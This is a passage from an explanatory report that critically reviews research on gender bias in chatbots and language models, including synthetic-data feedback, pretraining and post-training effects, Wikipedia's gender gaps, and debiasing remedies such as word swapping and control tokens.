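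If the longer list is the reason, it would also change the male share of the training data. If it put LIGHT's own share at 46%, the second model would have reproduced the imbalance without amplifying it; if LIGHT's share were still 73%, the model would have reversed it. Eaton and Naghavi's tables of results don't include the human replies, so they don't show which happened. The evidence that chatbots amplify LIGHT's imbalance therefore comes from a single experiment, and the one attempt to repeat it did not find the male surplus.

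### Replies to messages about "him" and "her"

In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) tested whether a chatbot replies differently when a message is about a woman. They took 300,000 Twitter messages and made a second version of each with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" became "she" and "dad" became "mom". They gave both versions to two models trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One model wrote its replies word by word, and the other retrieved the best match from 500,000 human-written replies.

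In one pair, the message said that somebody had a cute laugh and smile. The retrieval model replied to the version about a man that he is the sweetest, and to the version about a woman that she is cute "but she is also kinda evil".

| Replies | Writing model: man / woman | Retrieval model: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 36.8% / 40.1% | 21.1% / 23.8% |
| Strongly negative | 0.71% / 1.15% | 1.86% / 1.96% |
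| Family words per 1,000 replies | 22 / 35 | 138 / 147 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 / 3.0 | 9.5 / 8.4 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the writing model's use of career words. Programs labeled replies as offensive or negative, and gendered words may themselves affect those labels, so part of the gap could come from the measurement.

A follow-up study, *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), used 30,000 pairs of messages to test a dialogue model of very similar design, again trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. The model gave offensive replies to 17.5% of the messages about men and 22.3% of those about women. Family words were nearly five times as frequent in replies about women, compared with 1.6 times in the 2019 study. Career words were about seven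 times as frequent in replies about men. A model trained on Reddit discussions of films had gaps in the same directions. The direction of the bias therefore seems more consistent than its size, which differed greatly between the two similar Twitter models.

These experiments are sometimes cited alongside the LIGHT result, but they don't measure amplification. They compare replies about women with replies about men, without comparing either to the training data. If people on Twitter were ruder about women to the same degree, the models only reproduced that imbalance. Even the retrieval model, which could only choose replies written by people, could have amplified the imbalance by selecting insults more often than people used them.

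All these chatbots are tiny by current standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest. Amplification has since returned in a different form, because models now learn from text that earlier models produced.

### Training on a model's own text

If a model slightly exaggerates an imbalance and the next model trains on its output, the exaggeration can build up. In the earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 turns a male share of 73% into 75%. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, learns its male share exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, the share rises to 77%, then 80%, 82% and, after five rounds of sampling in total, 84%. At a temperature of 1, it would on average stay at 73%.

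Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether such feedback makes a model more biased. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of real professional biographies labeled by gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 of these biographies, with an equal number from each of 28 occupations. They then had the model write synthetic biographies and trained it further on those, for five rounds.

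They varied how the model generated biographies and how they trained it. In "seeded" generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and completed it, so about half of the text was synthetic. In "few-shot" generation, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one. They either kept training the same model from round to round or trained a fresh copy of the starting model each time. As a control, they trained a model repeatedly on the human-written biographies alone.

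To measure bias, they asked the model which of two related occupations a real biography described, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the percentage of women it identified correctly from the percentage of men. They then combined the 28 differences:

gap = √[ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₈²) / 28 ]

where d is the difference for one occupation in percentage points. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out, and gives large ones more weight. The gap was 10.3 in the original model and 13.2 after training on human biographies. It then changed as follows:

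| Training text | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Same | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot | Same | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded | Fresh | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot | Fresh | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human only | Same | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

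All 20 results for synthetic text are higher than any result for human text, which is good evidence that the synthetic biographies had an effect. The evidence that the bias keeps building up is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first round, and in the second row the gap later fell almost back to where it began. That fall may not be an improvement, since this model was also losing other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

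A few occupations account for most of the change. In the first row, nurses and attorneys contributed about two thirds of the increase in the sum of squares. By the end, the model's gender gaps for both occupations matched the familiar stereotype that men hold the senior job. When choosing between "nurse" and "physician", it recognised male nurses 43 percentage points less often than female nurses. When choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", it recognised female attorneys 49 points less often than male attorneys.

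The difference changed less consistently for other occupations. Proskurina and colleagues cite interior designers as an example of growing bias, but the difference there rose from 30 points in women's favour to 49 in the fourth round, then fell to 21 in the fifth. For fashion models, it went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's in a single round. The paper gives no margins of error, and swings this large suggest another run could produce quite different figures.

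The researchers' main conclusion is that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. The first seeded round supports this conclusion, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. They also point out that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text. A model's writing tends to be more predictable than a person's, so lower perplexity on that text doesn't show that the model was getting better.

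Another test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. For the model in the first row, the rate rose from 58% to 61% after one round but ended at 56%. A third test, SoFA, compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups. The same model's SoFA bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, so whether measured bias grows depends partly on the test.

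The study also measures something different from the LIGHT experiment. It shows that the model became worse at recognising people in occupations that don't match a stereotype, not that its biographies mentioned more men. Proskurina and colleagues caution that the results might differ for larger models or filtered synthetic text. Earlier research they cite found that keeping enough human text in the mixture can prevent or reduce the general loss of quality.

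Filtering can reverse the feedback. In an extension of their LIGHT experiment, Eaton and Naghavi had a model write new replies for its own training conversations. Nine times in ten, they used a reply only if it had no gendered words or about as many male as female ones, and otherwise kept the human line. A model trained on the result had a male share two to five points closer to 50% in all four groups of test conversations.

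## How far pretraining text explains gender bias in large language models

If a model and its pretraining text both associate engineers with men, the correlation suggests that the text caused the model's bias but doesn't prove it. The model may have learned the association from part of the text that researchers didn't examine, or during post-training. To show causation, researchers have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Pretraining is expensive, so most of the evidence is still correlational.

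Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with Dolma, the public corpus it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the model continue neutral sentences about a person's working day. Occupations with more female words in the corpus also had more women in the model's output.

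Each occupation's imbalance was measured as its distance from an even split, |m − 0.5|, where m is its male share. The average was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's output, equivalent to splits of 75 to 25 and 85 to 15. The model therefore appears to amplify the imbalance.

Some of this increase may come from the way they measured it. They counted individual words in the corpus, but classified each of the model's responses as a whole and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose every response has three gendered words, each with an independent 75% chance of being male. About 42% of responses would be entirely male and 1.6% entirely female. Once the rest were discarded, 96% of the remaining responses would count as male, even though the model had reproduced the corpus's 75% exactly. Real responses are less affected, because a story about one engineer usually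 keeps the same pronoun throughout.

### Removing particular articles

Some of the earliest causal evidence concerns word embeddings, which language software used widely before today's models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. Researchers can test for bias by checking whether science words are closer than arts words to "he", "man" and other male words. For a word c, they calculate

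g(c) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

and the bias score is

bias = [average g(science words) − average g(arts words)] / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of g across all the science and arts words. A positive score means that science is more strongly associated with men than the arts are.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used this test to trace bias to particular documents. They defined a document's contribution as the score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it. Retraining the embedding for every document would have taken far too long, so they derived a formula that estimates the effect of removing each one. When they removed sets of documents and retrained the embedding, they found that the formula had predicted the changes in the score very accurately.

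Removing the ten articles that the formula ranked highest from Simple English Wikipedia, an edition written in basic English, reduced the bias score by 40%. Removing ten articles chosen using a score based on PMI reduced it by only 4%. In a similar analysis of *New York Times* articles, some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words, which suggests why direct counts can miss influential documents.

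Ten articles could have such a large effect partly because of a weakness in the test. Many of the most influential *New York Times* articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test. An embedding learns a rare word from only a few documents, so removing some of them can considerably change how it represents the word. Removing 0.07% of the newspaper's articles reversed the score. The experiments show that text can cause measured bias, but they are a poor guide to how much ten Wikipedia articles would affect a modern language model.

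### Retraining a model on altered text

Trhlik and colleagues ran a similar test on a small language model. Each training run takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could train the model repeatedly on altered versions of its small corpus.

They first checked whether the small corpus resembled BERT's. The original BERT corpus is unavailable, so they rebuilt it from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Male terms made up 1.83% of the words in the rebuilt corpus and female terms 1.30%, so 58% of these gendered words were male, compared with 67% in the small corpus. They altered only the small corpus, so the experiment does not directly test the combination of Wikipedia and books.

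In the main experiment, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This made the corpus 59% larger. To check whether the extra text alone had an effect, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. They also tested several other changes:

| Change to the training text | Measured bias | Language ability |
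|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then nearly as good |
| Duplicate random sentences | Slightly lower | Same loss as with swapped sentences |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | Significantly lower | Slightly lower |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller reduction | Same loss as with toxic sentences deleted |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with a language model | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
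| Randomly change the gender and race of people mentioned | Lower than with swapped sentences | Slightly higher |

The swapped sentences had a similar effect in four runs with different random starting points. This is good evidence that the content of pretraining text affects measured bias, because duplicating random sentences reduced the model's ability by as much but its bias by much less. Duplicating the sentences with gendered words without swapping them would have been an even closer comparison, since those sentences may differ from the rest of the corpus in other ways.

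The experiment doesn't show that the surplus of male words causes the bias. Swapping male and female words equalises their numbers, but it also gives every male doctor a female counterpart and every female nurse a male one. To separate the two effects, researchers could balance the totals by repeating existing sentences about women, which would leave the women in their usual roles. If measured bias stayed the same, the associations between gender and role would matter more than the totals.

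How well the results apply to larger models is also uncertain. Trhlik and colleagues applied remedies to BERT and the small model after training, and compared how each remedy changed bias and ability in the two models. The correlation was 0.98, but it came from only about eight remedies, and the statistic they used tends to be high in small samples. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger ones.

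### What the bias tests measure

The bias score in these experiments is the average of scores from two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs compares a stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical one. StereoSet gives a model a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. Its bias score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotyped continuation above the contradicting one. Both tests also cover traits such as race and religion, so the combined score may not measure gender bias alone.

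A model with no preference scores 50% on either test, but so does a model whose English is too weak to recognise a stereotype. Among the 16 standard models that Trhlik and colleagues compared, those with better language ability tended to have higher bias scores (correlation 0.75). A remedy can therefore lower the bias score just by reducing the model's language ability. The duplicated sentences were a useful control for this effect.

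Earlier studies that Trhlik and colleagues cite also found a limited correlation between such scores and behaviour in practical tasks, at least for older models.

Another common test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In one sentence, a developer argues with a designer because "he" did not like the design, and the model has to decide who "he" is. The grammar allows either answer in half of the sentences and only one in the other half. A biased model gives more correct answers when the pronoun matches the stereotype for the occupation.

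WinoBias covers only stereotypes about jobs. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, show that other words in a sentence can also affect a model's gender bias. They had GPT-2 XL complete a sentence in which a chef says a recipe was crafted by "him" or "her". The model gave "him" 47% of the probability. When they replaced "the chef" with "someone", the figure fell to 35%. The rest of the sentence therefore favoured a woman, and the word "chef" made a man more likely. This is only one example, but it shows how a test of job titles could attribute too much or too little of a model's bias to the job.

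### When word counts don't predict the output

Even if the training text causes a bias, simple word counts may not predict it. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied programs that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. If a speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation must use "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man. The programs were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form appeared.

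On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70% of a term's occurrences. If the programs had always used the more common form, they would rarely have produced a feminine one. But between 85.5% and 92.1% of the feminine forms the main program produced were less common in the training data than their masculine equivalents.

The training data may still have influenced the program, which also received the speaker's voice as input. The dataset paired recordings with their translations, so the program could learn to associate voices with word forms. Most of these terms are more common in the masculine, so translating a woman's words correctly usually requires the rarer form. The result rules out only the simplest theory, that the program copies the most common form of each word.

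The researchers removed the program's information about the sound to see which forms it would prefer without the voice. Its average preference for masculine forms was then 74% to 81%, depending on the language, which is higher than their share of the training data. For example, the masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the occurrences of the Italian forms "diventato" and "diventata" in the data, but the program's preference for it without sound was 85%. The voice can matter a great deal, since in one case with sound the program preferred the feminine "diventata" by 99% to 1%.

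The program often inferred gender from how the speaker said "I". Hiding the most influential parts of the recording changed feminine forms to masculine in 52% to 67% of cases, but masculine forms to feminine in only 19% to 25%. This suggests that the program used masculine forms unless something in the voice led it to use feminine ones.

Programs trained on the same dataset also differed greatly in how well they used the voice. The main program chose the right form for 77% to 81% of feminine terms, compared with 39% to 50% for programs with a different design. Design may not be the only reason, because the main program had learned several languages together and the others only one each. But the results show that programs trained on the same data can have very different amounts of bias.

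In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and found that the form of a word can matter more than the sentence around it. Like other modern language models, BERT represents a word with different numbers in different sentences, so the numbers for "plumber" can in principle reflect whether the sentence is about a woman or a man.

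The researchers used 60 pairs of male and female words to find a direction that separates the two genders in the model's numbers. They then tested sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They scored each job title by how far its numbers lie along this direction, with a positive score counting as male. For job titles without a female ending, the published accuracies imply these percentages of male scores:

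| Occupation | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Done mostly by men | 93% | 91% |
| Done mostly by women | 40% | 40% |

The score changed greatly with the occupation but hardly at all when the subject changed from a man to a woman. A female ending on the job title did have a strong effect. For women in jobs done mostly by men, the score was correctly female in 83% of cases with such an ending and 9% without one.

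Klein and colleagues conclude that unmarked job titles default to male. Their results support this for jobs done mostly by men, but most of the scores for jobs done mostly by women were female, even when the sentence was about a man. The scores also describe only how the model represents the job title. The model might still continue a sentence about a woman with "she", because it could store the subject's gender elsewhere. The model was trained on only about 26 million words, and a larger model might make better use of the rest of the sentence.

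The experiment also doesn't show which passages in the books caused the pattern. The researchers classified jobs using Dutch employment statistics, not counts from the books, and didn't train a second model on altered text. They say they can claim correlation but not causation.

### How post-training changes the picture

Post-training can change a model's choice of gender substantially, even when the gendered words in the post-training data are almost balanced. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a version of Olmo 3 before post-training and after each of its three stages. They asked for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, and used a second model to identify the gender from each story.

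They used a regression to compare the odds of a female character at each stage with the odds in the base model, the version before post-training. The last column shows what the odds ratio would mean for an occupation in which the base model made half of the characters women:

| After this stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Women, if 50% in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
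| Learning from better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Practising tasks with a reward | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

The odds were higher at every stage than in the base model. It is less certain that they kept rising after the first stage, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The base model also can't reliably follow instructions, so it received the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received a request. This difference in prompts could account for some of the first increase, but not for any later ones.

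Gadhia and colleagues then examined the example requests and answers used in the first stage. Female words appeared only 7.7% more often than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, which should have pushed the model in the other direction.

These totals may not reflect the gender balance in the stories, which are only some of the roughly 2.1 million requests with answers in the data. If the stories were mostly about women, the model could learn to make its characters women even though the data as a whole were nearly balanced. Counting the men and women in the stories separately would show whether this is plausible, and retraining the model with the characters' genders changed would test it.

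The second stage may also have an effect that simple word counts don't show, because the model learns to prefer some answers to others. Thaler and colleagues found more male words than female ones in both the preferred and the rejected answers used to train a version of OLMo 7B, but the surplus was larger in the rejected answers. The model might therefore learn to avoid answers that favour men, despite the male surplus in both sets. Nobody has tested this by changing the answers and repeating the training.

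The extra women did not remove job stereotypes. If half of the artists in the Olmo 3 stories were women, the regression implies that women would be about 88% of the nurses, 19% of the engineers and less than 1% of the carpenters. Thaler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo 7B. Post-training increased the number of women in most occupations, but by less in those traditionally associated with men.

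Post-training also affected stories in which the prompt stated the character's gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories written from the same prompt. In the base model, stories about women varied more than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the men's stories much more varied but had little effect on the women's. The published estimates together imply that, after post-training, the women's stories were about half a standard deviation less varied than the men's. Someone who only counted female characters would miss this difference and see only a gain for women.

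### Why another study found little change

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, concluded that training models to follow instructions does not substantially change their biases. They tested Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B on WinoBias before and after this training. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The average size of this difference fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. Across occupations, the differences before and after training had a correlation of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon.

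This is compatible with the Olmo 3 result, because the two studies measure different things. WinoBias provides the pronoun, and the model has to identify which worker it refers to. The Olmo 3 prompts provide the occupation and leave the model to choose the gender. A model could start writing about far more women without changing its answers on WinoBias.

A high correlation also says little about the overall level of bias. If training halved the score for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. The same is largely true if a model makes more of its characters women in every job. In this invented example, post-training triples the odds of a female character:

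| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 10% | 25% |
| Chef | 40% | 67% |
| Nurse | 90% | 96% |

The average share of women rises from 47% to 63%, but the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. A study would therefore find a large change or almost none, depending on whether it reported only the averages or only the correlation.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a prompt affects bias. Across four models trained to follow instructions, direct questions and text continuation produced very similar patterns of bias, with correlations of at least 0.94. Mistral's results for direct questions match Llama 3 8B's in every digit, probably because of a copying error, so the evidence is better for the other models.

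A prompt can override a bias that persists through post-training, though the effect varies between models. When Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that most people in one occupation were men and most in the other were women, contrary to the stereotypes, its average bias fell from 27.8 to 9.3 percentage points. Its new biases correlated negatively with its original ones (−0.47). With "all" in place of "most", the correlation was also negative for Mistral and the larger Llama model, but remained 0.87 for Falcon. The researchers make no causal claim about where the biases came from.

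### Comparing generated biographies with Wikipedia

The Olmo 3 stories resemble short biographies of invented people. Gadhia and colleagues found that the model made characters women more often than American employment statistics would suggest, except in the occupations most dominated by men. They didn't compare the stories with biographies written by people, so their results don't show whether the model gives a woman's marriage more space than Wikipedia does, or describes her work differently.

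To test how far pretraining text explains a model's gender bias, researchers could give the model the same sources that Wikipedia's editors used and have it write about the same people. They could then compare how often the two sets of biographies mention spouses, children and achievements. If 30% of the Wikipedia articles about women and 15% of those about men mentioned marriage, but the model's versions mentioned it for 40% of the women and 15% of the men, the model would have widened the gap.

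A test that compares model-written biographies with Wikipedia articles would work better with people whose articles appeared after the model was trained. A model may have memorised a famous person's article, so the biography it writes could match the article even if it would write differently about someone unfamiliar. Researchers would also need to run the test before and after post-training to see which stage caused any difference.

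### Wikipedia's own contribution

No study appears to have isolated how much Wikipedia contributes to gender bias in a current frontier model. Brunet and colleagues removed Wikipedia articles from the training data of a word embedding, not a large language model. Trhlik and colleagues altered a corpus that combines Wikipedia with other material, such as children's books, subtitles and transcribed speech. Outside researchers usually can't see the training data of the leading commercial models, so they can't change it and retrain the models.

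With an open model, researchers could train one version on the usual text and another with Wikipedia replaced by the same amount of other writing. Since Wikipedia is also a source of facts, they would have to check that any change in bias did not come from a loss of knowledge. For a third version, they could keep Wikipedia but change how its biographies describe women and men. Removing only Wikipedia itself would leave copies and paraphrases from other websites in the training data, so they would also have to decide how to handle those.

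Each version would need several training runs, because random variation in training can change bias scores. Wikipedia is such a small part of Olmo 3's pretraining data that its effect could be smaller than the differences between runs. Failing to detect an effect would put an upper limit on Wikipedia's influence, but wouldn't show that it had none.

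## What editing, rebalancing and controlled training achieve

Volunteers can edit Wikipedia, while developers can change a model's training text or the way the model is trained. Each remedy affects only some imbalances. A new article about a woman raises the number of women covered but doesn't change what older articles say. Swapping "he" and "she" in a dialogue changes how often each word appears, but the characters still do the same things.

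### Writing the missing biographies

On Wikipedia, a link to an article that doesn't exist yet appears in red. The volunteers of Women in Red, founded in July 2015, write the missing articles about women, which turns these links blue. Groups such as Art+Feminism and 500 Women Scientists hold "edit-a-thons", where people meet in libraries, museums or universities to write and improve articles together.

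When Women in Red began, 15.5% of biographies on English Wikipedia were about women. The share passed 20% in December 2024 (Smith, *Celebrating a Milestone*) and was 20.38% in June 2026. It rose by almost half a percentage point a year until it passed 20%, and has risen by about a quarter of a point a year since. Some slowing is likely even if volunteers work as hard as before, because each new article changes the share less as the total number of biographies grows.

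These totals don't show how much of the rise the campaigns caused. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) reports that women's share of new biographies rose from 7% in 2001 to 23% in 2022, and credits editors' efforts. But it describes the rise as steady, so much of it probably came before Women in Red existed.

Studies of academics provide better evidence because they identify who wrote each article. In the study of American biology professors, 163 of the women's biographies dated from 2015 or later. Bayer and Czarking0 report that Women in Red members created 78 of these and students on university courses created 13. Dolan's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (2026) gives a total of 197 biographies for 2,104 women. Without the 78 Women in Red biographies, 5.7% of the women would have had an article, compared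 with 7.5% of the men. The campaign's effect is probably smaller than this suggests, since other editors might eventually have written some of those articles.

Venus traced the gap in Wikipedia coverage between equally notable female and male economists to unwritten articles rather than deletions. That gap has since closed. Editors with no link to gender-equality initiatives favoured men when choosing whom to write about in the 2000s, but have chosen evenly since 2011. Editors from the initiatives favoured women.

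Venus also estimated that having a Wikipedia article brings a researcher about two more news mentions a year. Researchers who are becoming famous may gain both an article and press coverage, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. To avoid this, she used the gradual introduction of a translation tool across Wikipedia's language editions to predict when new articles would appear.

The Annenberg School for Communication describes a study by Langrock and González-Bailón of about 3,000 biographies created or edited at edit-a-thons. Only 250 were new, so most of the work went into existing articles and did not change the number of women covered. The women's articles from these events were longer and had more views on average than either men's articles or other women's. But organisers may have chosen better-known women, which would explain some of the extra views.

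The same articles had fewer infoboxes, and readers who followed links from other pages were less likely to reach them. The subjects' professions may explain part of the infobox gap, since articles about artists and scientists have fewer infoboxes than those about athletes and politicians. The shortage of links is harder for an event to fix, because someone also has to edit the articles about a woman's colleagues, teachers and employers.

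*Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* found a similar problem among 9,540 people born between 1750 and 1950. Of the links in the main text, 9.8% went from a woman's biography to a man's and 6.2% from a man's to a woman's. An informal check of a few articles suggested that women's biographies often link to men's biographies that already existed, and editors of the men's pages less often add a link back.

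In the study, women with Wikipedia articles had stronger connections to other people than men did, a sign that women face a higher bar for inclusion. The difference was smaller but still present among articles added in March, when campaigns to write about women take place.

None of these studies measured whether campaigns change the wording of biographies, such as how often a biography mentions a husband. Edit-a-thons don't prevent the nominations for deletion that Tripodi studied.

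### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. Dinan and colleagues tried it on LIGHT by copying every dialogue that contained a gendered word and using a program to replace each gendered word in the copy with its partner from a list.

LIGHT's persona for the king's chief wife shows how this works. These are shortened phrases from the persona, with the result of swapping:

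| Original | Swapped copy |
|---|---|
| the king's chief wife | the queen's chief husband |
| the women that he has married | the men that she has married |
| his concubines | her concubines |
| the kingdom of my father | the kingdom of my mother |
| my sons will become the king | my daughters will become the queen |
| the death of my husband | the death of my wife |

Together, the original and swapped versions contain equal numbers of male and female words from the list. The original has a woman who depends on a powerful husband, and the swapped version has a man who depends on a powerful wife, which weakens the association between women and dependence. But both characters still describe themselves entirely through their families, and swapping can't give either of them an occupation or an ambition.

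A program that swaps gendered words may have to leave "concubine" alone, because it normally means a woman and has no common male equivalent. Eaton and Naghavi used a list of 1,049 words to count gendered words, but a list of only 421 to swap them. Names also cause errors. One persona belongs to farmer Bob's wife, and a program that changes "wife" but not "Bob" turns her into farmer Bob's husband.

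Grammar also makes swapping difficult. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a program that always chooses "him" would turn "her concubines" into "him concubines" when swapping the new persona back.

Swapping gendered words might give a queen several husbands in a fantasy game, which does no harm, but in an encyclopedia it can make true sentences false. For example, it would change "first woman" to "first man" in "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize." A developer who swaps words throughout Wikipedia risks teaching a model false history along with more balanced pronouns.

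If every gendered word had a partner, swapping would make the male share of LIGHT's gendered words exactly 50%. In the replies of the model that Dinan and colleagues trained this way, about 68% of gendered words were still male, down from 88% without any remedy. (These overall shares, and those below, are estimates that weight the four groups of test replies as before.) The remaining surplus could come from the model's earlier training on Reddit, words without partners, or the way the program chooses its replies.

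Gendered words also fell from 2.8% of the model's words to 1.1%, although swapping doesn't remove any from the training data. One plausible reason is that "king" and "queen" now split the probability that "king" used to have, so a neutral word is more often the most probable choice.

In Eaton and Naghavi's version of the experiment, the model started with no male surplus, and swapping lowered the male share to between 34% and 44%, which was further from an even split in every group. Swapping may therefore shift a model towards female words even when there is no male surplus to correct.

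In 2022, Rebecca Qian and colleagues proposed perturbation augmentation, which uses a trained model instead of a word list to rewrite text about a person from one group so that it describes a person from another. The model can take the whole sentence into account, which should help it choose between "him" and "his" when replacing "her", but it can still make a true biography false. Trhlik and colleagues tested a similar remedy, random changes of gender and race, and found that it worked better than adding swapped sentences.

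Developers can also apply swapping to a model that is already pretrained. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued training BERT and several related models on text balanced this way. They then hid a gendered word in sentences about occupations and compared the probabilities each model gave to the male and female options. For the smaller version of BERT, the bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". The researchers report no loss of performance on other language tasks.

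These are large reductions, but swapping balances the same kinds of words that the test uses to measure the models' preferences. The test doesn't show whether the models would describe a female engineer's work differently from a male engineer's. These models are also designed to fill gaps in text, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

### Collecting new characters and dialogues

Dinan and colleagues also paid people to write new material for LIGHT. Annotators first swapped the gender of existing personas and changed the other people mentioned to match. Doing this by hand avoids the grammatical errors. Workers then wrote new characters. The researchers say they left out all the new men because, despite the instructions, three quarters of the new characters with a gender were men.

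The paper reports a total of 2,629 new personas, but its table lists 2,979, including 120 men among the newly written characters, so it is unclear exactly which ones the researchers kept. By the table's count, the enlarged collection has 646 female and 608 male characters, and the male share of gendered references in personas fell from 74% to 53%.

The dialogue changed much less. Workers were asked to assume that women and men were equal in the game's world, and they wrote 507 new conversations. These contain 6,658 lines, about 6% as many as the original dataset. Even if the new conversations used gendered words as often as the original ones, and all of those words were female, the male share of gendered words in the combined dataset would fall only from 73% to about 69%.

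Unsurprisingly, the new material had little effect by itself, lowering the model's male share from 88% to about 83%. It also made gendered words more frequent and left the replies with fewer words in common with the human ones. Where the human reply had both male and female words, the model's male share rose from 80% to 87%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that each remedy improved every measure.

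Eaton and Naghavi also trained a model with the other two remedies but without the new dialogues. Its results were within about two percentage points of those for all three remedies, and Eaton and Naghavi question whether the new dialogues were worth their cost. But word counts are a poor test of the dialogues, whose purpose was to add interesting and independent women. Neither study measured whether the models' female characters became more independent.

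### Choosing the gendered words with a label

The third remedy uses control tokens, like the labels that steered replies "as" or "about" a woman. Dinan and colleagues sorted LIGHT's replies into the four bins from their amplification test, according to whether a reply contained no gendered words, only male ones, only female ones or both. During training, they added the bin's label to the end of the conversation, just before the reply the model had to learn. After training, a developer could choose the label to steer the model's replies.

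In the main comparison, the researchers gave the model the label of the human reply it was trying to match. They then tested what happened when they used the same label for every conversation. These are the results for the model that combined all three remedies:

| Label | Gendered words | Male share | Overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the human reply | 2.7% | 75% | 12.0 |
| Always none | 0.2% | 67% | 11.6 |
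| Always male only | 6.6% | 98% | 10.6 |
| Always female only | 5.0% | 13% | 10.6 |
| Always both | 9.5% | 53% | 9.8 |
| No remedy, no label | 2.8% | 88% | 11.4 |

The last column is an F1 score, which measures how many words the model's replies share with the human ones.

The labels clearly work, but when the model was given the same labels as the human replies, its male share was almost the same as the humans' 73.5%. Using those labels removed most of the amplification but kept the imbalance in LIGHT. A chatbot in use would also have no human reply to take the label from, so somebody would have to choose the label.

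Neither the "none" label nor the "both" label produced ordinary conversation with equal numbers of male and female words. Always using "none" almost eliminated gendered words, and two thirds of the few that remained were male. Always using "both" gave a nearly even split, but gendered words were more than five times as frequent as in human replies. A developer could instead choose a label at random for each reply, with "male only" and "female only" equally likely, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

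A classifier rated 10.37% of replies from the model with all three remedies as offensive, compared with 14.25% for the model without remedies and 13.0% for the human replies. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the three remedies, so the labels may not have caused the drop.

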